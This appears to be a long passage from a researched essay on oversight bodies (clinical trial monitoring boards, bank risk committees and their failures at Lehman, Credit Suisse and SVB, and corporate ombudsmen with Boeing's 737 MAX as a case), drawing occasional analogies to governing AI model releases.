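A board can also do harm by stopping a trial too soon. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 matched trials that had not, across 63 medical questions. On average, the relative risk (the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if the other trials showed a 20% reduction in deaths, the stopped trials would typically show a 43% reduction, because 0.8 × 0.71 is about 0.57.

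The exaggeration was worst in small trials. The ratio was 0.37 in stopped trials with fewer than 200 outcome events and 0.88 in those with more than 500. A formal stopping rule did not eliminate the exaggeration. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of trials that had not stopped early showed no statistically significant benefit.

Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) objected to this comparison in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*. They argued that Bassler and colleagues had sorted the trials by their results, which would itself make the two groups' results differ. If twenty teams test the same drug in the same way, the trials with the luckiest results are the most likely to stop early. Removing them lowers the average of the rest, so comparing the two groups overstates how much stopping early exaggerates the drug's benefit.

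In their reply, Bassler's group pointed to a second comparison that included the stopped trials in the average. The ratio was then 0.85, so a true 20% reduction would look like 32%. This is probably the fairer figure, though the group argued that it could understate the exaggeration, because journals favour striking results and an apparent success can discourage further trials.

Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that trials stopped early tend to overstate the benefit, but noted that statisticians can correct for it. They saw a serious ethical problem in giving people a worse treatment just to measure more precisely how much worse it is. Bassler's group answered that researchers rarely publish the corrected figures. In the Interim..., a podcast with Scott Berry, one of the original critics, has since repeated the case against the 2010 study.

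Bassler and colleagues think estimates of harm can be exaggerated in the same way. In CAST the exaggeration seems to have been small. The death rate on the two drugs was 2.5 times the placebo rate when the board met, and about 2.4 times in the final count. Journal Watch (1991) reported that count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

### How often sponsors refuse

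Reliable figures for how often sponsors reject a board's advice are hard to find. In late 2014, the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership between public bodies and private companies, surveyed 76 board members and 67 people who organise trials or analyse their data. Members said sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations. CTTI (2015) reports that board members in a focus group had not felt pressure to reach a particular decision, and that any pressure they did feel came from other members.

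These answers provide little evidence of how sponsors respond to unwelcome advice. Most recommendations are to continue, which sponsors can easily accept, and regulators and ethics committee members in another focus group said that boards rarely prompt a change. The board members were also describing their own independence, and the response rate is unknown because recipients could forward the invitation.

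*A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* examined who decided to end trials for futility. Investigators made the decision on the monitoring board's advice in 30 cases, the board itself made it in 3 and the sponsor in 3. Another 15 reports did not include this information. Because the survey covered only trials that stopped early, it could not count those that continued against a board's advice.

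At CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015), some participants worried that regulators would never learn that a sponsor had ignored its board. Others feared that boards able to contact regulators directly would do so before the sponsor had time to respond. The cancer trial protocol in *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* addresses both concerns. The steering committee sends every board report to the ethics committee and must tell the ethics committee when it does not follow the board's advice.

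### Why some boards succeeded

The sponsor's character does not fully explain why Vioxx patients fared worse than those in ILLUMINATE. In 2004 another monitoring board recommended stopping a Vioxx trial because of heart problems, and Merck withdrew the drug from sale on 30 September (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). That trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so Merck could not attribute the difference in heart problems to a protective effect of naproxen. The CAST and ILLUMINATE boards also had easily interpreted comparisons, and they were counting deaths.

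VIGOR's board consisted of rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician. This suited a trial about stomach damage in people with arthritis, but when the drug turned out to endanger the heart, the board had no cardiologist to challenge the favourable explanation.

None of the four sponsors is known to have rejected advice to stop. In VIGOR the board saw the warning and did not recommend stopping, so a binding power to halt would have made a difference only if its members had been willing to use it. AstraZeneca disagreed with its board, but the board could take its complaint to government agencies backing the trial. If the board could have written only to the company, the public would probably have had to rely on AstraZeneca to correct its own figure.

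## How bank risk committees are built, and whether they reduce risk

A bank's risk committee oversees every risk the bank takes, from home loans to currency trades, whereas a drug trial's monitoring board follows one product. Its directors' job is to approve how much risk the bank takes and to find out when managers take more. They cannot try to eliminate risk, because a bank makes its money by lending to people who may not repay.

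In 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the US Congress required larger listed banks to have risk committees. A government commission concluded the next year that "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" had been a key cause of the crisis. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2022), Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues wrote that they knew of no scientific evidence from before the law that requiring risk committees would help. Some large banks already had one. Fifth Third Bancorp in Cincinnati, for example, set up a compliance committee in 2002 and renamed it the risk and compliance committee a year later, according to Bank Director.

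### What American law requires

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010, required listed bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks) with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee separate from the audit committee (Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson, 2023). The Federal Reserve, which supervises these companies, set out the details in its Regulation YY, which it finalised in March 2014. The Fed also required companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, a duty that does not appear in the Act itself (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, 2019). In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for a risk committee to $50 billion as well.

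The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires companies with at least $100 billion in assets to have a board committee that only oversees risk management. The committee must have a written charter, report directly to the full board and receive a report from the chief risk officer at least every quarter. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, at least one member must have managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. Only the chair must pass tests of independence, which exclude anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years or is a close relative of a recent executive.

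Under the Fed's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the chief risk officer must report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, and the officer's pay must be consistent with giving an objective assessment of risk. An officer who objects to the chief executive's plans can therefore take those objections to the committee, but the rule does not specify who can dismiss the officer.

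The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks while the Fed supervises their parent companies, has rules on dismissing a bank's head of risk management. Its "heightened standards" began as a supervisory programme in 2010 and became formal guidelines in 2014 (OCC, 2025). Under the guidelines, the board or its risk committee must approve the appointment, removal and pay of the head of risk management, who has unrestricted access to the board. If the risk managers and the chief executive disagree significantly about a risk, the risk managers must tell the board or the committee. If a bank falls short of the guidelines, the OCC can demand a plan to fix the problem and then enforce the plan with an order.

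Far fewer banks may have to meet these standards in future. In late 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). The agency could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that it considered highly complex or unusually risky. Most large banks could choose the framework that suits them best, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (2026). In a separate final rule, the OCC (2026) withdrew its guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from severe financial stress.

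### How a limit works

A risk committee works mainly through limits and rarely votes on a single loan or trade. The limits are based on the board's risk appetite statement, a written account of how much and what kinds of risk it will accept.

Suppose a bank's board decides that a severe recession should not cost the bank more than $2 billion, and allots $600 million of this to loans on office buildings. The risk managers estimate that these loans would lose 20% of their value in such a recession. The bank limits office loans to $3 billion, because 20% of $3 billion is $600 million. It also sets a warning level at $2.7 billion, so managers have time to react.

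The bank has $2.9 billion in office loans when a lending team proposes another of $200 million. That would bring the total to $3.1 billion, above the $3 billion limit, so the team cannot approve the loan itself. It can turn the borrower down, sell some existing loans first or ask for an exception. At this bank, the chief risk officer can let the total exceed the limit by up to 5%, or $150 million, for thirty days, and any larger or longer exception goes to the risk committee.

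A bank can also breach a limit without making a new loan. Borrowers may draw on credit the bank has already promised them, or a fall in property prices may lead the risk managers to raise their estimate of losses. Whoever finds the breach reports it, and the risk managers judge how serious it is. The OCC's guidelines call for the bank to set rules on when to tell the board and the regulator, explain in writing how it will fix the breach, and impose consequences on the people responsible.

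If the lending team wants a permanent limit of $3.5 billion, the expected loss in a recession rises to $700 million. The directors must then cut the loss allowed elsewhere in the bank by $100 million or accept a larger total loss. With a limit, they have to choose before the bank makes the loan. A team that reaches its limit also has to stop unless someone gives it permission to continue, so a committee doesn't have to intervene as it would to stop an approved product.

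The limit only works if the estimate behind it is accurate. If office loans actually lose 30% in the recession, the bank loses $900 million without breaking the limit. Managers can also raise a limit each time they reach it. Former executives told Treasury & Risk (2012) that JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office raised its limits on positions and sometimes ignored them, as the bank's chief executive encouraged it to take more risk. The office had at least five chief risk officers in six years. It lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. A US Senate inquiry found that when the office breached a limit that January, the bank adopted a new model that roughly halved the measured risk, which ended the breach without the office reducing its positions.

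### Approving a new product

A limit does not help much with a product the bank has never sold, because nobody has yet worked out how to measure its risk. Banks therefore have a separate approval process for new products, which is the closest banking equivalent to deciding whether to launch an AI model. Corporate Compliance Insights lists pre-approved products among the ordinary controls on traders, who may trade only those products.

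The business team first describes the product, its customers and its expected profit. Specialists in risk, law, compliance, accounting and technology then check whether the bank can value the product, record it properly and measure its own possible losses. They may reject the product or attach conditions, such as a cap on early sales. A committee of senior managers usually makes the decision, and the bank reviews the product again after some months of trading. The Basel Committee, in which supervisors from major economies agree on common standards, advises banks to delay a new product until they have adequate processes to manage its risks.

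The directors on the risk committee may see only the largest proposals. The people who can stop most products are employees, so their effectiveness as a check depends largely on whether they can refuse profitable business without damaging their careers.

### The three lines of defence

Banks divide this work into three lines of defence. The first line is the people who take risks to earn money, such as lenders and traders. They must identify the risks they take, stay within the limits and report breaches. This duty prevents them from treating risk as someone else's responsibility.

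The second line consists of risk managers, under the chief risk officer, and compliance staff, who check that the bank follows the law. They choose how to measure risk, propose limits and monitor whether the first line stays within them. They should challenge a lender's judgment as well as record it, so their pay should not depend on the profits of the business they check.

Internal auditors form the third line. They test whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board's audit committee. They do not approve loans or set limits, because they would then have to audit their own decisions.

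When a property developer seeks a $50 million loan, for example, a lender in the first line assesses the developer and proposes the loan. A credit officer in the second line checks the assessment, confirms that the loan fits within the limit and can refuse it. A year later, an auditor might examine sixty such loans and find that nine relied on out-of-date property valuations. The auditor would report a weakness in the process, which the first two lines would then have to correct.

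The directors oversee all three lines from outside. The arrangement can fail if each group relies on the others. A lender may take less care because a credit officer will check the loan, while the credit officer depends on information from the lender. Auditors normally examine a decision after the bank has taken the risk, so they can seldom stop it.

### Strong risk managers and safer banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of the strength of each bank's risk management from six measures. Four were whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether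 an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger by "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis, roughly a typical gap between banks, had 10.6% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Over 1995–2010, the difference was 5.4% when they compared different banks and 13.2% when they followed the same banks over time. With those 1995–2010 differences, a 4.7% fall on a bad day would shrink to about 4.4% or 4.1%, a useful improvement but not enough to save a bank close to failure.

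It is unclear which part of the index mattered. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with the two parts that describe the board committee. In the longer data, when Ellul and Yerramilli followed each bank over time, neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of the committee was significantly linked to tail risk by itself.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) focused on who banks' chief risk officers reported to. They collected data on 372 American banks but could establish the reporting line at only 85. From July 2007 to December 2008, shareholders in these 85 banks lost 26% on average. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns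 about 28 points lower.

These differences are very large, but with only seven banks in the first group and six in the second, a few unusual banks could have produced them. The study also does not test the Fed's arrangement, in which the officer reports to both. Shareholders' returns are not the same as safety, since a bank's failure also hurts its depositors, its borrowers and sometimes taxpayers.

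In the sample of 85, having a risk committee was associated with a return about 31 points lower, and each meeting the committee held in the year with a return about 5 points higher. On those estimates, a bank with a committee did better than one without only if the committee met at least seven times a year, compared with the four meetings the Fed's rule requires.

### Why these results do not show that a mandate works

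If ten cautious banks with powerful risk officers lost 2% in a crisis and ten aggressive banks without them lost 6%, a researcher would find that banks with powerful risk officers lost four percentage points less. But if the cautious banks would have lost 2% even without those officers, a law requiring the aggressive banks to hire risk officers would not reduce their losses. Their managers could appoint someone with little authority and keep taking the same risks.

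Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of such lasting differences. Banks whose shares fell most during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Following one bank over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not that of a change in attitude to risk, such as when a frightened board cuts risky lending and promotes its risk officer in the same year.

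To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own attitude to risk should not affect what its peers did. Higher predicted scores were still linked to lower tail risk. But banks of similar size tend to share lines of business and supervisors, which could affect their risk in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong controls restrain risk and that changing attitudes affect both controls and risk, and they consider these two effects very difficult to separate. Aebi and colleagues had no comparable test because they could find no valid way to isolate cause.

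Some of what these studies measured is also hard to require by law. A regulator can make a bank appoint a risk officer, but it is harder to make traders listen to that officer.

### What happened when the law forced banks to act

Dodd-Frank made a better test possible, because some banks set up risk committees only when the Act required them. Using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared 14 banks that had no risk committee when the Act passed with 38 that already had one. If compulsory committees reduce risk, risk should have fallen more at the 14 banks than at the 38.

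Banks that had to set up risk committees did not reduce their risk more than banks that already had them. The main measure of risk, how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, fell sharply in both groups after the Act, and slightly more at the banks that already had committees. A second test compared banks on either side of the $10 billion threshold and also found no significant effect.

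The evidence on chief risk officers was even thinner, since only 4 banks had to appoint one and 19 already had one. Risk at the 4 banks rose relative to the other 19 by 23% of the typical level, but this result disappeared when Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises a later version of the study, which extended the data to 2018. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of 120 variations of the test, significantly higher in 14% and not significantly different in 83%. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction. The larger share showing higher risk is weak evidence that the mandate did harm, because the variations reuse the same small set of banks.

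The 2019 study covered 14 banks, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also excluded banks that failed or were bought by another company, so it cannot show whether a committee makes collapse less likely. This gap is serious because preventing a rare disaster may be the most valuable thing a committee does. Still, the claim that compulsory committees made banks safer needs other evidence.

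### Why a committee might leave risk unchanged

*Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (LeBow College of Business, Drexel University, 2023) suggests one explanation, which is that the banks with most to gain had already acted. Stulz and colleagues found that larger and more complex banks were more likely to have a committee before the law required it. They also argue that a committee working for shareholders should aim for the most profitable level of risk, which may be higher than the current one. Directors who trust their risk managers' figures may reasonably let the bank take more risk.

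Risk officers can encourage risk too. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, studied why banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives. They suggest that the officers wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk and saw derivatives as a way to get it. Pernell also told the University of Toronto that other managers may have relaxed because the appointment suggested someone else was handling risk.

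Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees, who described doing substantial work. The chairs wanted direct access to the risk managers, and many spoke with bank supervisors themselves. Supervisors considerably influenced what the committees discussed. This influence may matter more than the committees' formal powers, since separate research cited by Stulz and colleagues found that banks that received more attention from supervisors took less risk.

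A risk committee can also weaken the rest of the board if other directors leave risk to its members. *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (Today's General Counsel, 2023) reports that the lawyer Richard Cassin suspects this happened at Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which all had separate risk committees when they collapsed in 2023.

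## Banks whose risk committees did not stop the losses

Lehman Brothers, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank each had a board committee responsible for risk when they took the risks that led to their largest losses. Investigators later examined each bank's records and interviewed staff, so a good deal is known about who saw the danger and what they did about it.

A committee can fail in two main ways. Its members may not learn of a danger in time, or they may know enough to act but still not do so, perhaps because they want the profit or would rather not confront the chief executive. Better reports would help with the first problem but probably not the second.

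### Lehman Brothers: limits that rose with the risk

Lehman, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The court approved a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to examine why it had failed and whether anyone might be liable. In 2006 Lehman began keeping more property investments and risky corporate loans instead of selling them on. Its net assets grew by 48% in little more than a year, according to *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010).

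Lehman's main limit was its "risk appetite", the amount it was prepared to lose in a year. At the end of 2006 it raised this limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion, although its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion. It also changed the formula behind the limit, and the old one would have produced a limit several hundred million dollars lower.

Lehman used up the new limit within months. In May 2007 it agreed to help buy Archstone, a large property company, and took on a $2.3 billion stake that it hoped to resell quickly. Managers left this stake out of the risk calculation until August, though including it would have shown at once that Lehman was over its limit. After they included it, Lehman stayed over the limit for several months and then raised the limit again. By December 2007 it was $4.0 billion, 74% higher than a year earlier.

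A second limit capped the size of any single corporate loan. In late 2006 senior managers stopped enforcing it because the firm had lost business by keeping to it. Antoncic and the head of the credit business, Alex Kirk, wanted to keep the limit, but the chief executive, Richard Fuld, and two other executives overruled them. By July 2007 Lehman had agreed to about 30 deals that exceeded it.

Antoncic had little protection when she disagreed. Lehman's risk managers reported to the head of a business line in 2006 and 2007, according to the bankruptcy examiner's testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (Valukas, 2010). Press accounts before the bankruptcy attributed Antoncic's removal in 2007 to her opposition to the firm's growing risks.

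Lehman's finance and risk committee met only twice in 2006 and twice in 2007, according to Wood's *An oversight oversight*, half as often as American rules now require of large banks. But in January 2007 managers told the board about a large increase in the firm's risk limit, and the directors agreed that Lehman needed to take more risk to compete. Managers later told them more than once that the firm had exceeded the limit.

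Lehman ran monthly stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis, but the tests left out its commercial property and private equity investments. When staff included them in an experimental test in 2008, the estimated loss was $9.4 billion, $7.4 billion of it from those investments. The committee's papers had mentioned the omission that January, but none of the directors whom Valukas asked about it remembered noticing.

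The board could have rejected the strategy, told managers to sell assets or replaced Fuld, but its role in setting the risk limit was less clear. According to Lehman Brothers' slides, the executive committee, a group of senior managers, was responsible for approving risk appetite each year. Valukas could not establish whether the board was asked to approve the limit or merely told about it.

Fuller reports might not have changed the outcome. Directors generally told Valukas that they would have liked to know more about serious, lasting problems with risk, but would not necessarily have acted. He was examining whether they could be sued, so they had reason to be careful about what they said. Still, they had approved the growth and continued to support it after hearing that the firm was over its limit. The main problem seems to have been that the directors were unwilling to intervene, although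 they may simply have believed that the investments would pay off. Valukas found no grounds for a claim against them over risk management, partly because Lehman had no legal duty to obey its internal limits.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Valukas considered Lehman's main regulator, also knew about the breaches. Lehman had told the SEC that the risk limit was a "binding constraint". In October 2007 SEC staff learned that the firm was more than 20% over a limit it had recently raised, and asked only whether the breach had been reported to the right people inside Lehman. The SEC's former chairman told Valukas that the agency's legal authority covered only Lehman's brokerage subsidiary. Valukas disagreed because Lehman had accepted supervision of the whole group to avoid European regulation.

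### Credit Suisse: a danger the directors never discussed

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, defaulted in March 2021 and cost Credit Suisse about $5.5 billion. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews and a collection of over 10 million documents and other records.

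Archegos made most of its bets at the bank through swaps, in which the bank paid Archegos any gain in a share's price and Archegos paid the bank any loss. The bank took a deposit, called margin, in case Archegos could not pay. In 2019 it cut the standard margin on these swaps from an average of 20% of a position to 7.5%, after Archegos said that a competitor required less.

The margin was also fixed in dollars. On a $100 million position, for example, a 7.5% margin is $7.5 million. If the shares doubled in value, that $7.5 million would cover only 3.75% of the position, and Archegos could have withdrawn its gains. If the shares then fell 10%, Archegos would owe the bank $20 million, and the bank would hold only $7.5 million to cover a default.

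The bank had capped its estimated loss on Archegos in a severe market crash at $250 million, but by 22 July 2020 the estimate was $828 million. The managers who dealt with Archegos persuaded the risk managers to use a milder "bad week" scenario instead. On 1 September the estimate was still nearly twice the limit. In February 2021 the risk managers doubled the limit to $500 million, shortly after lowering Archegos's credit rating.

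The credit analyst who covered Archegos warned his supervisor that the first-line risk team was understaffed and run by a former salesman. The former salesman had previously handled the Archegos account. The analyst and his supervisor pressed for changes, but more senior risk managers gave them little support.

Credit Suisse had recently created a committee for this kind of client, after losing $214 million on another fund. Its members were managers, and the investment bank's chief risk officer co-chaired it. The committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline for reducing the risk. It next discussed Archegos on 8 March 2021, when Archegos had $20 billion of swap positions with the bank, four times as much as the next-largest client.

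The committee decided that the bank should move Archegos to margin that rose with risk, and ask it for $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. Staff had already sent Archegos a proposal that would have required about $1.3 billion immediately. None of the committee's members could later recall where the $250 million figure came from. The bank never collected the $250 million, and between 11 and 19 March it paid Archegos $2.4 billion in gains that Archegos was entitled to withdraw.

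The bank had a contractual right to demand more margin from Archegos at three days' notice, but staff saw this as a "nuclear" option that could end the relationship. The bank's eventual loss was more than 340 times the $16 million of revenue that Archegos had brought in during 2020.

The board's risk committee could have told managers to use that right, but it had little reason to. Archegos appeared in the committee's papers only once, in December 2020, on page 47 of an appendix that listed many other clients, and the minutes record no discussion of it. The lawyers found no evidence that anyone had taken the repeated breaches to the board. Even the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of 24 March, when it told the bank it could not meet the next day's payment.

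The managers' committee was supposed to refer a case upwards only if its members disagreed, and the risk managers on it rarely challenged the business. The directors therefore lacked information largely because managers below them were unwilling to act. A power to halt would not have helped the directors unless someone had told them which activities might need halting.

The finding that nobody told the board favours the board, which commissioned the investigation, but the minutes support the finding. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* criticises the lawyers for not addressing an American rule that required the swap business's board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports filed with regulators. The investigation covered the bank's conduct, so it does not establish what supervisors made of those reports. After the loss, the bank dismissed nine people and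 cancelled or recovered $70 million in bonuses (Fortune, 2021). American and British regulators imposed fines over the affair in 2023.

### Silicon Valley Bank: a breach that a new assumption removed

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed on 10 March 2023.

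The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and concluded that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks. The bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. It also had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, while rates were rising quickly.

In April 2022 SVB responded to a breach by changing the model it used to estimate how a rise in interest rates would affect the value of its bonds and deposits. Higher rates make bonds worth less, but they make cheap deposits more valuable to a bank, because borrowing the same money elsewhere would cost more. The longer the model assumes customers will leave their money in place, the larger this benefit becomes.

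Suppose a bank has $100 million of bonds, $90 million of deposits and $10 million of its own capital, and interest rates rise by two percentage points. If the bonds have an average life of about five years, they lose roughly $10 million in value. If the bank assumes depositors will stay for two years, it counts a gain of about $3.6 million from paying them low rates, so its net loss is $6.4 million, or 64% of its capital. If it assumes they will stay for four years, the gain doubles to $7.2 million and the net loss falls to 28% of capital. A bank with a limit of 30% would no longer be in breach, even though its bonds and customers were the same.

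SVB's depositors left much sooner than its new assumption implied. The directors could have ordered managers to sell bonds or buy protection against rising rates, but the bank instead removed some of the protection it had. The Fed's review found that the board did not get adequate information from managers and did not hold them accountable for the risks. The changed model could have misled directors in 2022, but it does not explain why they had tolerated earlier breaches, so the committee seems to have lacked the will to act as well as the information.

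Supervisors had noticed many of SVB's weaknesses. When the bank collapsed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The Fed acknowledged that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found.

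SVB's former managers and parent company dispute the charge of recklessness. At a 2026 trial over $1.7 billion in deposits, the parent argued that regulators were using hindsight to condemn reasonable decisions (Sanneh, 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*). The bank's former treasurer testified that he had never seen anyone do anything he believed endangered the bank (Law360, *Ex-SVB Treasurer Says No Risky Actions Taken Before Failure*). An expert for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, testified that SVB's officers knew the risks were excessive and did not stop taking them.

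*FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 28 August the judge found that managers at SVB's parent company had negligently put yield ahead of safety, and let the FDIC keep the deposits. The ruling supports the view that the danger was visible at the time, at least to managers.

The Fed has also ordered a new review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first review as a rushed internal exercise of limited scope. But a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) questions the independence of the new reviewer, a consulting firm with apparent ties to a former Fed official who had loosened the rules for large banks.

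### The losses nobody sees

These three cases cannot show how often risk committees fail, because investigators write reports about banks that lose billions and not about bad loans that a committee turned down. Suppose the committees at a group of banks faced 60 dangerous positions over ten years and stopped 57. They would have failed 5% of the time, but the public would hear only about the three failures and might conclude that committees are useless. If the committees had faced only six dangerous positions, the same three failures would mean they failed half the time.

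There is occasionally evidence of losses that a bank prevented. Before Lehman's managers stopped enforcing its limit on single loans, the limit had forced the bank to turn down or reduce its part in several large deals. Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo dealt with Archegos, as Credit Suisse did, but reported only immaterial losses. Archegos told Credit Suisse that its other banks charged higher margins and adjusted them as risk changed, which probably helped limit their losses. But some banks may also have sold their shares faster after the default, and the Credit Suisse investigation does not link the three banks' small losses to a board committee.

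A risk committee's failure can also go unnoticed if no loss follows. Credit Suisse let Archegos exceed its limits for about a year before the bank lost any money. If Archegos had sold its shares gradually in February 2021, the bank would have recorded a profitable client, and outsiders would probably never have heard about the breaches. A list of disasters therefore leaves out both the committees that prevented losses and those that failed to act but were lucky.

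The same imbalance puts pressure on a bank's internal limits. When a limit blocks a deal, managers can see the fee a competitor earns, but the loss they may have avoided is hypothetical. Lehman's managers gave up the single-loan limit because they could count the business they had lost because of it. In the summer of 2007, when some executives feared the firm could not fund all the loans it had promised, a senior officer, Ian Lowitt, reminded colleagues that such limits exist because "markets do seize up."

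## Ombudsmen and internal complaint channels, with Boeing as the main case

The credit analyst who raised concerns about Archegos at Credit Suisse got little support from senior risk managers. Many companies let employees bypass their managers in such cases, through an ombudsman or a complaints hotline. Neither can stop a loan or a product launch, so they help only if a warning reaches people who can act on it and do.

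### What an ombudsman can and cannot do

An employee can talk privately to a corporate ombudsman about anything from a bullying manager to a suspected danger in a product. The ombudsman explains the employee's options and may pass on the concern, mediate, or tell senior leaders that several people have raised the same problem. The ombudsman does not rule on who is right.

The profession's four principles (independence, impartiality, confidentiality and informality) make employees more willing to talk, but they also limit how the ombudsman can respond. An older version of the International Ombudsman Association's standards gives the ombudsman sole discretion over whether and how to act on a concern. Managers therefore cannot order the ombudsman to drop a complaint, and the employee cannot make the ombudsman pursue it.

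The ombudsman can reveal what an employee said only with permission, unless there appears to be an imminent risk of serious harm. If an engineer fears that an AI model due for release in six weeks could help someone build a weapon, the ombudsman has to decide whether that risk is imminent. The ombudsman must also be impartial, so they cannot campaign against the release, even after hearing from ten worried engineers. Because the office is informal, it does not run formal investigations, and directors who want proof need someone else to collect it.

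Even if a company promises confidentiality, a court may still order its ombudsman to testify. In February 2026 the American Bar Association urged states to adopt a model law on ombudsmen. The International Ombuds Association welcomed this as a sign that confidentiality and the profession's other principles were gaining recognition.

A hotline is more formal. Employees file a report by phone or online, often anonymously, and the company records it and assigns someone to investigate.

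### Boeing's warnings stayed below the board

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had larger engines than the previous model, and their position tended to tilt the plane's nose up in flight. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor, and bad weather or a bird could make that sensor give false readings. In October 2018 and March 2019, the software forced two aircraft into dives, and the crashes killed 346 people.

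Much of what is public about the directors' role comes from a shareholder lawsuit in Delaware. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, set out the facts largely as the shareholders alleged them, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that detailed allegations are true. The two sides settled before the allegations could be tested at trial.

From 2011 to August 2019, Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk but concentrated on finance and production. Employees' safety concerns went to a Safety Review Board run by middle managers, which had no way to pass them to the directors.

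Some employees had anticipated problems. In 2013 engineers proposed a system to detect false sensor readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In late 2015 an engineer asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In the summer of 2018 a senior engineer at the 737 factory wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and told his superior that the military had shut down operations for less. The superior replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization". The engineer's complaint never reached the directors. It was about conditions in the factory, so it would not have exposed the software flaw, but the directors would have learned from it that experienced staff were worried about safety.

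After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, estimated that without a software change the fleet would have a fatal accident every two to three years. Boeing's own analysis supported this estimate. But the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the directors that the aircraft was safe and blamed the airline's crew. The board first discussed the crash more than three weeks later, in an optional call. In February 2019 it decided to delay any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished theirs, and the second crash happened two weeks after that decision.

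Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash. But the directors had some warning. In November 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software from airlines and pilots. One director forwarded a summary to Muilenburg, who told the board that the article was "categorically false". Nothing in the court's account suggests that the directors pressed him further. An ombudsman could have given them a second account to compare with his, but they would still have needed to be willing to doubt him.

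### The duty to find out

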